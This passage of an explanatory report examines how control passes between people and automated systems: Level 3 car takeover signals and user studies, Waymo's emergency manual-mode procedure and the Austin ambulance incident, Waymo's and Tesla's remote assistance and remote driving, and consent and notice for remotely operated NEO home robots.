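The timing, strength and type of signal vary with the situation. If the driver seems unfit, the car shortens the wait and may intensify the next signal. If the driver remains unfit, the car takes corrective action. The driver can interrupt at any point, for instance by changing mode immediately. A fit driver who disagrees with the proposed change enters a "negotiation" with the system.

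For example, the car may detect a traffic jam ahead or an incoming text message and suggest that the automation take over. It then goes through the signals in the same order as when it needs the driver to take back control.

Van Grondelle and colleagues also simplified the modes, so the driver sees only three: Manual; Assisted, in which the driver shares the task; and Piloted, which covers Levels 3 and 4. They chose amber interior lighting for Assisted mode because it attracts attention, and purple for Piloted mode because it attracts less.

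The lighting continues after the transfer, so the driver can check it at any time for confirmation. But the final design has no coloured lighting in Manual mode, so when a driver takes back full control, the lighting confirms it by going out. Regulation 157 has the same weakness.

### How the researchers tested it

The ritual was based on a questionnaire answered by 26 Tesla Autopilot users, followed by a test with six people. In that first test, strips of light on the pillars beside the windscreen counted down to the takeover. Participants did not know exactly what to do after the first alert. They wanted to know how much time was left and would have liked the car to confirm that the handover had succeeded.

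Six people are too few to show how common these difficulties are, but their request for a confirmation is notable because the designers had not included one. The redesign added a preparation stage with a vibrating seat and written messages.

Muthumani and Wang (2022), whose study Van Grondelle and colleagues summarise, put 24 people in a driving simulator and distracted them with a game on a touchscreen. They compared a basic interface with one with 33 lights on the steering wheel and one with 20 on the windscreen. Before a planned change of control, the lights went out one by one to the sound of a ticking clock. For an unplanned change, they pulsed red. Two-thirds of participants ranked the steering-wheel lights first, but the interfaces' scores for usability and desirability did not differ significantly.

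The experiment tested changes between Assisted and Piloted mode, so the driver never returned to driving without assistance, where the meaning of a missing light matters most. The results are about preference, and a driver can like a signal without knowing which mode it stands for.

Two other experiments tested more directly whether people understand the modes. In one, 16 people thought aloud as they looked at different interfaces. Some showed how reliable the automation was, and others showed icons for what the driver should be doing. Participants understood the information about the automation better. About 77% of their statements were correct, although they had received little or no explanation.

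Van Grondelle and colleagues take this result as a sign that the interface was intuitive. It is respectable for first-time users, but nearly a quarter of the statements were wrong. The statements were of several kinds, including predictions of what would happen next, so the figure does not mean that people were wrong about who was driving a quarter of the time.

Tinga and colleagues (2023) developed the coloured lighting further. After sessions with experts and focus groups, they showed 18 people four modes in virtual reality: manual driving, driving with assistance, automation with the driver on standby, and automation that lets the driver sleep. They asked participants to think aloud, interviewed them and gave them questionnaires, improving the design as the tests went on. Participants understood the resulting interface well and found it usable and undemanding.

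However, some participants doubted that they would know what they had to do, because the cabin's colour does not indicate a task. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can recognise a mode more easily than they can work out their duties in it. A car probably needs to show both the mode and the driver's duties, at least until the driver has learned the colours. Regulation 157 combines a symbol for the active automation with a picture of hands on a wheel when the driver has to act.

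Tinga and colleagues changed the design during testing to fix problems quickly, so the 18 participants did not all judge the same interface. The participants also viewed modes presented to them in virtual reality, which is easier than noticing an unexpected change on a busy road.

### The limits of a single ritual

In the project's larger evaluations, people generally found the takeovers safe, timely and easy to follow. Some were unsure how urgent a request was or why the car had made it, and others thought the signals took too long. In an Italian road trial, participants preferred the strongest warning for urgent cases, which combined a sound with a tug or vibration from the seat belt. They wanted it to escalate faster so that they could tell it apart from a routine message.

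These complaints show a disadvantage of using one sequence for everything. A familiar sequence helps drivers know what comes next, but an emergency should not begin the same way as a suggestion to relax while the car drives. Some participants also thought the car suggested automation too often when messages arrived, a complaint similar to the one airline crews made about compulsory callouts.

Some drivers also did not understand an icon of a steering wheel with one hand on it, which meant that they only had to monitor the automation. Under Regulation 157, a picture of hands and a wheel means that the driver must take over. A driver who has seen similar pictures with different meanings in different cars may not be able to tell from the picture what to do.

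### Whether hands on the wheel are an acknowledgement

Taking hold of the wheel is faster than speaking, and it gives physical evidence that the driver is taking control, rather than a promise. A pilot does the same by shaking the stick.

A pilot's shake of the stick has one agreed meaning, but a driver may touch the steering wheel to steady themselves, adjust their position or get ready to take over in a few seconds. Regulation 157 narrows the possibilities by requiring an attentive driver and a response to a request, but the car still has to infer what the driver meant.

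Experience with Level 2 cars could make this harder. Many of them regularly prompt drivers to touch the wheel to show that they are still supervising, and the assistance then continues. A driver used to this might treat a Level 3 takeover request as another such prompt, take hold of the wheel, glance at the road and go back to a phone. But taking hold of the wheel in a Level 3 car can switch the automation off. Some of Mediator's participants also worried that people would mix up the levels of automation.

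In *How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?*, Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues (2021) found that drivers often do not take over in one step. The 19 people in their simulator tended to move back and forth between their other task and the driving, especially when they had more time. This is harmless while the automation is still driving, but dangerous if the car treats an early glance at the road as a takeover and switches off the automation, and the driver then returns to the other task.

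A longer warning would give drivers more time to prepare, but also more time in which to touch the wheel before they had finished what they were doing. A car could reduce this risk by requiring the driver to hold the wheel and watch the road for a few seconds before it gives up control, though there may not be time for this in an emergency.

A driver who has fully accepted control may still not be ready to use it well. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured how people drove in a University of Leeds simulator after automation switched off. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Under Regulation 157, the transfer could be complete more than half a minute before the driver's steering is steady.

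These steering measurements are evidence of how ready the drivers were, not of who they thought was in control. Someone who keeps correcting the steering almost certainly knows that they are driving. But a driver whose hands rest lightly on the wheel on a straight road may look steady while believing that the automation is still on, and the measurements would not reveal the mistake until the road curved.

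Taking hold of the wheel is thus a good way to acknowledge the request and good evidence that the driver can steer, but it is poor evidence that the driver knows the automation has stopped. The car can make this known with a clear signal after the switch-off, such as "You are driving". Regulation 157 sets only a minimum, so manufacturers are free to add such a signal. It would take a moment of the driver's attention during a takeover, but a driver who had touched the wheel only to silence a warning would learn straight away that the car was no longer steering.

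## Driverless taxis and remotely driven cars

Unlike a Level 3 car, a driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel who can take control. If it stops in front of an ambulance, a police officer who has never driven such a car may have to take over. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a procedure for this.

### How an officer gets control

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), updated in March 2025, covers the company's Jaguar I-PACE cars. An officer or firefighter who needs to drive one takes these steps:

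1. Contact: The officer calls a hotline, for instance by scanning a QR code on a side window, or presses a "disengage" button on the steering wheel, which starts a call inside the car.
2. Identification: The officer says who they are. A hotline caller also has to identify the car by its licence plate or location.
3. Request: The officer asks Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode.
4. Wait: The officer follows the staff's instructions, which may include proving their identity.
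5. Test: The officer tries to change gear or to switch the car on or off. If either works, the car is no longer in autonomous mode.

The "disengage" button in step 1 is poorly named, because pressing it only starts a phone call, and the car stays in autonomous mode until the staff authorise the change. Sailors on the McCain also misunderstood what their emergency button did.

Waymo's *First Responders* page lists a separate guide for the newer Ojai vehicle, as well as other versions for California. Police in four cities told PERF, a policing research organisation, that procedures also differ between companies. An officer who has learned the steps for one driverless car may therefore need different steps for another.

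### What the car blocks in the meantime

The I-PACE will not drive itself if a door is open, an airbag has deployed, the car is in Park or the parking brake is on. An open door is the only one of these conditions that an officer can easily create without Waymo's help. In autonomous mode, the gear selector and the parking brake control do not respond, and the start-stop button will not turn the car off.

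If the doors are locked, Waymo's staff can unlock them remotely, or the officer can break a window. The guide tells responders to keep a door open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt power. An open door stops the car from driving itself, but it does not let the officer drive. The car can still roll, so the guide recommends wheel chocks.

An officer who gets in and shuts the door before the car is in manual mode removes this protection. Waymo's staff can confirm by phone that the car will stay where it is, but the officer has to rely on what they say.

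### Comparing the steps with a cockpit exchange

| Waymo's procedure | Nearest step between pilots | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The officer asks for manual mode | A claim, "I have the flight controls" | The officer is asking for control, not taking it |
| Staff check who is asking | None | Two pilots in a cockpit already know each other |
| Staff authorise manual mode | An acknowledgement, "You have the flight controls" | The person who replies was not driving |
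| The officer tries the gears | The visual check or stick shake | The officer has to test the car |

In a cockpit, the pilot who acknowledges a claim of control also releases the controls. At Waymo, a person authorises manual mode but the car's software is what stops driving, so a staff member could authorise the change and wrongly believe that it had taken effect.

The test in step 5 guards against this. It is the last confirmation in the procedure, and the officer gets it by trying the controls instead of relying on an announcement by the car. An officer can't pass the test by repeating a phrase from memory, which is what the captain at Douala did. The test adds almost no time, since anyone driving the car away has to select a gear anyway.

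A successful gear change shows who has control. If the gear selector does not respond, either the car is still in autonomous mode or it has lost the 12-volt power the selector needs to shift in or out of Park, so the officer should go back to the phone.

The guide has no section on returning the car to automated driving after someone has driven it. In an ordinary traffic stop, where the officer doesn't drive the car, Waymo's staff can ask the officer to confirm that the car may drive on.

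### Austin, 1 March 2026

Early on a Sunday morning, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in the nightlife district of Austin, Texas. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. In a bystander's video, a woman pleads with the car to move, and a man suggests getting into it.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the QR code with his phone. About 30 seconds later, he was able to climb into the front seat. He then needed nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to disengage the automation and drive the car into a parking garage.

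These intervals total about a minute and a half from the officer's arrival, which matches one figure in The Texas Tribune (2026). The newspaper also gives the time as within two minutes. Waymo says the entire episode lasted less than three minutes, but that includes the time before the officer arrived.

A spokesperson for the local ambulance service said that its crews train for stuck driverless cars and that this one did not significantly affect patient care or the wider response. Waymo thanked the responders and said it was committed to learning. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called blocking an ambulance in an emergency "an unacceptable operational failure".

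The exchange worked in that the officer got control and nobody reported any doubt about who was driving. But it didn't help the ambulance in the video, whose driver had to find another route. If there had been no other route, the same minute and a half could have mattered much more.

Part of the delay came from preventing unauthorized people from taking control of the car. If anyone could take over a driverless taxi by opening the door and pressing a button, the bystander might have moved it sooner, but a thief could also drive it away. An instructor who takes the controls from a student doesn't have to prove their identity, because the student already knows who they are.

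Waymo might save time by starting the exchange itself. Under the guide, staff can call the car before anyone presses a button, so they could be on the line when an officer reaches the door and authorise manual mode while the officer gets in. The published times do not show how much of the last minute the officer spent identifying himself, waiting or driving, so it is unclear how many seconds this would save.

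Training probably helped, since the officer followed the steps in Waymo's guide. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, and Smart Cities Dive describes an online course that the company created with the Governors Highway Safety Association. Dallas was less prepared than Austin. Waymo had begun operating there the week before the shooting, but officials were still working out their procedures afterward.

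### When nobody answers, or the car does not move

Waymo's procedure depends on someone answering the call. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a passenger on a highway who feared a crash and pressed the car's support button. Nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own. A passenger is not asking for manual mode, but an officer at the roadside who needs it would be just as stuck if nobody answered.

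For that case, the guide tells responders to move the car by "appropriate means" and warns that this will probably damage its sensors. This is the closest the procedure comes to an instructor's right to take over without a reply, although it lets responders clear the road without giving them the ability to drive the car.

For San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo had a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars. It also sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre. A company employee at the scene should not have to prove their identity to a stranger by phone, but the team still has to get through the traffic that the stuck car is blocking.

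According to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, first responders have intervened in at least six similar incidents, so the one in Austin was not unique. The count does not measure how long responders usually wait for control.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent developers of driverless cars a letter saying it had found a clear pattern of interference with first responders. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the companies had until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem. It was not clear how the regulator would punish them. The letter didn't name any company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* interprets the details as pointing to Waymo.

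California has since introduced fines for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The delay in Austin was no more than a tenth of that limit. The rule may discourage companies from abandoning a stuck car, but it gives them little reason to shorten a two-minute exchange to one minute.

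Officers usually want a driverless car to follow their hand signals, as a human driver would, rather than to drive it themselves. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 partly because the cars had trouble at intersections where people were directing traffic. An officer who waves a human driver on can see the driver nod or start to move. If a driverless car stays still, the officer can't tell whether it has failed to recognise the signal or is waiting for a gap.

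### Why remote assistance leaves the car in control

Waymo staff normally help a car out of a difficult situation by remote assistance, advising the car without driving it. Waymo's *Fleet response* explains how this works. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, the car may send an agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can look at live camera views, rewind them, and answer. In the hardest cases, the agent proposes a path.

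The software keeps driving while it waits for an agent's answer, and it may reject that answer. In one case Waymo describes, an agent suggested a route that a cyclist was about to cross, and the car held back until the way was clear. Most requests end before an agent has answered, because the software resolves the question itself.

A car that may refuse an agent's advice keeps control authority, so the two do not need an exchange to settle who is driving. The car also remains in control if an agent does not answer its question. Waymo says that a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says much the same of Aurora's driverless trucks, which nobody can drive remotely.

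Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio supports the claim that the agents are not secretly driving the cars, but it does not measure how often the cars need help. Seven companies refused to disclose that to a US senator, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, March 2026).

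### When the car accepts bad advice

In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus. According to The Texas Tribune, a preliminary NTSB report found that the car did so because a remote agent had wrongly told it that it could. Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

The case shows that a car's ability to reject a suggested path protects only against mistakes its software can detect. The software can compare the path with sensor data to avoid hitting a cyclist, for example. But a car often requests help because its software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, and the software may then have little information to check the answer against.

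An agent who trusts the car to reject bad advice may also answer less carefully. The agent and the system's designers could then each rely on the other to catch mistakes, much as the two flight instructors in the Aeronca Champ each left the landing to the other. The published finding doesn't establish that this happened with the school bus.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, rejects the companies' distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

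Koopman is right that an adviser can cause a dangerous manoeuvre without touching the controls. The distinction between advising a car and driving it remotely still matters when the link fails, because a remotely driven car loses its driver, while a car that was only receiving advice can carry on without it.

However, a car cannot always pull over. Markey's office points out that the companies assume a car can reach a safe place without guidance. The car in Austin was a problem because of where it had stopped.

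### Remote driving at Tesla

In remote driving, control has to pass from the car to a distant person and back again. Tesla allows this as a last resort in its driverless taxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025. Tesla's letter to Markey of March 2026 describes the conditions:

1. The car's software or a passenger asks for help, and Tesla's internal system assigns an operator. Operators can't connect to a car whenever they like.
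2. The operator first tries everything short of driving, such as giving advice, changing the destination or nudging the car a short distance forward or back.
3. If none of that works, the operator may seek direct control. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph, and the system checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car.
4. The car's software grants access.
5. The operator drives at up to 10 mph, for a limited time.

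According to another part of the letter, direct control can begin only from a standstill, slightly stricter than the 2 mph limit. Under either rule, Tesla follows the same principle as the remote-control locomotives, which have to stop before one operator can hand over to another. Operators also have to prove their identity with a hardware device before connecting.

In step 4, the machine giving up control sends the acknowledgement. This is a safeguard, because an operator cannot take over a working car unless its software acknowledges the handover. The requirement could also block a needed takeover, since a car may need help because its software has gone wrong. Someone would then have to go to the car, which is the delay Tesla wants remote driving to avoid.

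Tesla calls the operator's control temporary but does not describe how the operator hands it back to the car. An operator who disconnects needs to know whether the car has resumed driving or will stay still, just as an officer needs to know that manual mode has begun. The low speed limit makes a mistake during this handover less dangerous.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, although the company says it has no remote drivers. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, out of a traffic lane and onto the shoulder of a fast road. The agent cannot steer freely, but the car would move because a person had told it to. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

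### Delay and lost connections

A remote driver sees the road late, and the car responds late to the driver's commands. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 mph covers nearly nine metres in that time, while a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph covers 1.3 metres.

Waymo says it avoids remote driving because it is sensitive to delay. A message between one of its cars and an agent typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way if the agent is in the United States, and 250 if the agent is in the Philippines. A remote driver would need video to arrive from the car and commands to travel back, so the total delay would be roughly 300 or 500 milliseconds, plus the driver's reaction time. Half a second matters much less when an agent is answering a question about traffic cones.

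Commands can also be a hazard if they arrive after the situation has changed. May Mobility, another company that answered Markey, says its system blocks expired commands, which is a form of timeout.

Markey asked the companies what their cars do if the remote connection fails. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter and said that parts of its other answers would reveal trade secrets. This omission is serious because a lost link could leave a remotely driven car moving with nobody in control. If Tesla used the 1.25-second limit that Control Chief typically sets on its locomotives, a car would travel about 5.6 metres at 10 mph, or 36 metres at 65 mph, before it began to brake.

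| | Who controls the car | What has to happen first | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote assistance | The car | Nothing, as control does not pass | The car keeps driving and looks for a place to pull over |
| Tesla's remote driving | The remote operator | Low speed, system checks and access granted by the software | Not disclosed |
| Waymo's manual mode | The person in the driver's seat | Authorisation by Waymo's staff | A responder who cannot reach the staff has to move the car by other means |

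Markey's office found no federal standard in the United States for any of these remote operations, so each company decides how much delay is acceptable. A voluntary industry guideline from 2023 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Waymo says that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo's programme complied with the guideline.

A remote driver and a police officer could also try to move the same car. Tesla says remote driving can avoid the wait for a first responder to move the car, but at a busy emergency scene an officer may reach it while the operator is still connecting. As a simple safeguard, the car could refuse remote control once a door opens, until the officer and the operator have agreed who should drive.

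## Robots taken over by a remote operator

A household robot can get stuck on a chore, just as a driverless taxi can get stuck in a street, and its maker may then have an employee take over remotely. The employee moves the robot around someone's home and looks through its cameras. The people in the home may want to know who is moving the robot and who can see them.

A remote operator can take over NEO, a humanoid robot from the Californian company 1X. It stands 5 ft 6 in tall, weighs 66 lb and has a soft, padded body. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month.

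### How an owner arranges a session

NEO works on its own by default, according to the company's product page, 1X's *NEO*. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", an employee who guides it through the task. Press accounts fill in most of the steps:

1. **Schedule:** The owner chooses a time and, as Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains, sets up a list of the harder tasks for the operator.
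2. **Permission:** The operator cannot connect without the owner's permission, according to The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework*. The owner should also be able to declare parts of the home off limits and blur faces in the video.
3. **Takeover:** The employee puts on a virtual-reality headset and operates the robot, seeing and hearing what it picks up.
4. **Signal:** Lights in the robot's ears tell people in the home about the operator.
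5. **End:** The owner can stop the session at any time, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports.

It is less clear when the owner gives permission. In most accounts, booking the session seems to be enough. But Shapiro (2025), in *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches*, writes that the owner must actively consent each time an Expert connects. Shapiro drafted the article with help from ChatGPT, so it is weak support for this detail.

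Whether a remote operator must get a fresh "yes" before connecting matters because consent can go out of date. An owner might book a session on Monday for Thursday afternoon, forget about it, and have a friend round on Thursday. The owner can postpone if the operator has to ask again, but has to remember to cancel if Monday's booking is enough.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not mention remote sessions. Customers agree to separate terms of sale when they buy the robot.

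### Guiding the robot or driving it

1X's remote operators, whom it calls Experts, have often controlled NEO directly. The company says they "guide" NEO or "remotely supervise its actions", terms that would suggest remote assistance if applied to a driverless taxi. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot before its launch, a person controlled every action remotely, according to DroneXL. Fetching a bottle of water from the fridge took more than a minute, and folding a sweater took two minutes.

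One test in 2025 is weak evidence of how much a customer's robot will do by itself. 1X wrote in April 2026 that NEO was already better than advertised. But OODAloop reports that the company has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous, so buyers will find it hard to predict how often they will need an operator.

An operator could give both kinds of help in one session. The operator might watch while NEO loads a dishwasher, take over to free a jammed rack, and then let the software continue. Control would pass from the software to the operator and back, although the owner approved only one session.

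1X advertises that owners can also pilot NEO from anywhere with the mobile app and a virtual-reality device, and people in the home can give it spoken instructions. A session may therefore involve an employee, an owner at work and a teenager in the kitchen, each expecting the robot to obey. The software needs a rule for whose commands to follow, and everyone involved needs to know that rule.

### No customers to ask yet

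1X planned its first American deliveries for 2026. In *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, 1X said it was giving priority to its own staff, who test the robots in their homes, but still promised to start delivering to customers that year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*.

So there was no customer experience by then to show whether the sessions work as 1X describes, or how 1X has changed them in response. The staff tests may make the sessions look clearer than they are, because employees, unlike a customer's guests, are likely to know what the lights mean and when an operator might connect.

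### Consent, notice and acknowledgement

A pilot who says "I have the flight controls" both accepts control and gives notice of having it. With a remotely operated robot, the acceptance and the notice can be separate, and different people need them.

| Signal | Question it answers | Who needs the answer | How NEO provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | May an operator take over? | The operator | The owner schedules the session and gives permission |
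| Notice | Is an operator in control now? | Everyone near the robot | Ear lights |
| Acknowledgement | Has the robot's software handed over? | The operator | Not described in 1X's launch announcement |

The owner consents before the takeover, so consent does not show that the takeover has begun. An owner who books an operator for two o'clock, for example, does not know at ten past two whether the operator has connected or is running late.

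The ear lights could settle that, but accounts differ on what they mean. BGR reports that they turn blue when an operator "has permission to take over". Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* reports that, according to 1X, they light up when remote control is active. Shapiro also gives this second meaning. The product page says only that the lights communicate "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)".

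Suppose the owner allows an operator to connect between 2:00 and 3:00, and the operator connects at 2:20. If blue means permission, the lights are blue for 20 minutes while NEO is still acting alone. If it means active control, they turn blue when the operator takes over. The first meaning is more cautious about privacy, since people would behave as if someone were watching before anyone was. But it doesn't help a person decide whether to speak to the robot or to its human operator.

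Under the second meaning, the light comes on for remote control. An Expert who only supervises may still be watching and listening while the software moves the robot, so the light could stay off while a stranger looks into the room. 1X could fix this by using one signal to show that the camera link is open and another to show who is moving the robot.

Using the same lights for battery level and attention also makes them harder to interpret. A guest who sees a blue ring has no reason to connect it with an employee in California. Participants in Mediator's tests were similarly unsure what coloured cabin lighting meant, even though they had come to look at the interface.

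A light alerts only people who can see it. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* points out that 1X's launch video encourages owners to leave home while NEO cleans, although the company's FAQ tells users to stay attentive. An owner who is out would need the notice on a phone. A child at home may have no phone and may not know that a parent booked a session.

### What the operator and the software have to settle

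The operator needs to know that NEO's software has stopped making its own decisions. If it hasn't, the operator may reach for a glass while the software tries to put it away, which is dual input between a person and a machine. At the end of the session, the risk is that neither controls the robot. The operator may take off the headset while NEO is holding a full saucepan, expecting the software to resume, while the software waits for another command.

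A handover would not give the operator control of the whole robot. A two-legged robot has to balance continuously, and it could fall if its balance depended on a home Wi-Fi connection. 1X runs safety-critical functions on NEO's own computer, so an operator who takes over the arms probably leaves some functions to the software. As with NATO's drones, both sides have to confirm which functions are being transferred.

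The operator's posture may also differ from the robot's at takeover. Someone may put on the headset with both hands in their lap while NEO is holding a plate above a sink. If the robot immediately copied the operator's position, it would swing the plate downwards. 1X lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second, or 80 cm in a tenth of a second. NEO's soft body should make a collision less harmful, but the plate would still break.

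The misplaced lever at Nogales was the same kind of fault. In a sensible sequence for NEO, the software would stop at a stable point and hold still, the operator would line up with the robot's arms, and the software would release the arms only after that. The operator's display would confirm the change. At the end of the session, the operator would keep control until the software reported it was ready.

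### How factories protect the person standing next to the robot

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires a single point of control. A worker programming a robot arm often stands within its reach, holding a control unit called a teach pendant. Once the worker has put the robot under local control, nobody can start it or take it out of local control from another station. The selector the worker uses to switch modes must also show which mode is active.

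The worker beside the robot starts the transfer of control, and no one else has to accept it. The equipment then blocks commands from elsewhere. This might inconvenience an engineer in a control room, but waiting for that engineer's agreement would leave the worker at risk. The 2025 edition of the standard keeps this principle.

NEO's sessions reverse this arrangement, because the household is within reach of the robot and the person in control is far away. A household version of the factory rule would let anyone in the room end remote control immediately, and would stop the operator from reconnecting until someone there agreed. 1X promises that owners can end a session at any time, which would partly satisfy this rule. But if ending it requires the owner's app, a babysitter or a visiting grandparent can't do it. NEO understands speech, so a spoken "stop" that works for anyone would be an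 obvious addition.

Stopping also needs a definition. A locomotive stays upright when a yard worker applies the emergency brake, but a two-legged robot could fall over if its power is cut. When told to stop, NEO should probably stay upright, keep its grip on whatever it is holding and stop moving its arms. If the owner ended the session for privacy, it should also cut the operator's video and sound at once, without waiting to put anything down.

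### How two surgeons share one robot

In dual-console surgery, two surgeons sit at separate consoles and see the same picture from inside the patient, but each instrument follows only one surgeon at a time. The arrangement is common in training, where an experienced surgeon can give a trainee one instrument, keep the others, and take the first one back if the trainee gets into difficulty.

On Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, surgeons reassign an instrument with a touchpad, and the displays show which console controls it. The instrument starts to follow the new surgeon's hand only after the surgeon matches the grip of the hand control to the instrument's jaws. This keeps the instrument from opening and dropping the tissue it is holding.

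That match works as an acceptance because a surgeon who isn't at the controls cannot make it by accident. In this setting it is also better than a spoken acceptance, because it shows that the receiver's hand is in the right position. It would suit NEO's operators for the same reason.

The surgeons have an advantage over a household because both have trained on the system, both expect instruments to change hands, and each can see what the other's instruments are doing. People in a household may have to infer from a coloured light that a remote operator has taken over.

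### Whether people nearby can tell

Someone who misses the ear lights cannot reliably tell from the robot's movements whether a person is controlling it. DroneXL notes that several reports described NEO's movements as slow and erratic, at a time when a person was controlling every movement. A viewer could easily have blamed the clumsiness on immature software. As the software improves, smooth movement will not identify a human operator either.

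Robot makers' videos give the public little practice in telling who is controlling a robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of them on 28 October 2026 for a statement, in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was acting by itself. Three had one, all from the company Figure. One was partly labelled and five had no label. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. None of the videos indicated when a person was steering.

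Ten videos are a small sample, and a label is a company's own claim about its robot. The count also doesn't measure what viewers believed. But someone who has watched these videos may never have seen a robot maker mark the moment when a person takes over.

The Robot Report argues that 1X would need to be upfront about when its robots are under remote control and should protect the operators' anonymity. These aims are compatible because a household needs to know that a 1X employee is present and what the employee can see and do, but not the employee's name. NEO could say aloud, "A 1X operator is now controlling my arms and can see and hear this room." A person at home could then accept or refuse, and NEO would announce the end of the session aloud too.

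If someone at home had to reply, an owner couldn't have the laundry done while everyone is out. The owner could instead accept through the app just before the operator connects, as Waymo's staff must authorise manual mode before an officer can drive. If nobody answered within a few minutes, the session would lapse and the laundry would be delayed.

1X could test whether people can tell when a remote operator is connected, using the homes of employees who already have its robots. At random moments, during remote sessions and outside them, it could ask everyone in the home who is moving the robot and whether anyone outside the home can see them, then check the answers against its connection records. It could run the test first with the ear lights alone, then with a spoken announcement that someone has to answer. Visitors' answers would be the most useful because nobody has told them what the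 blue light means.
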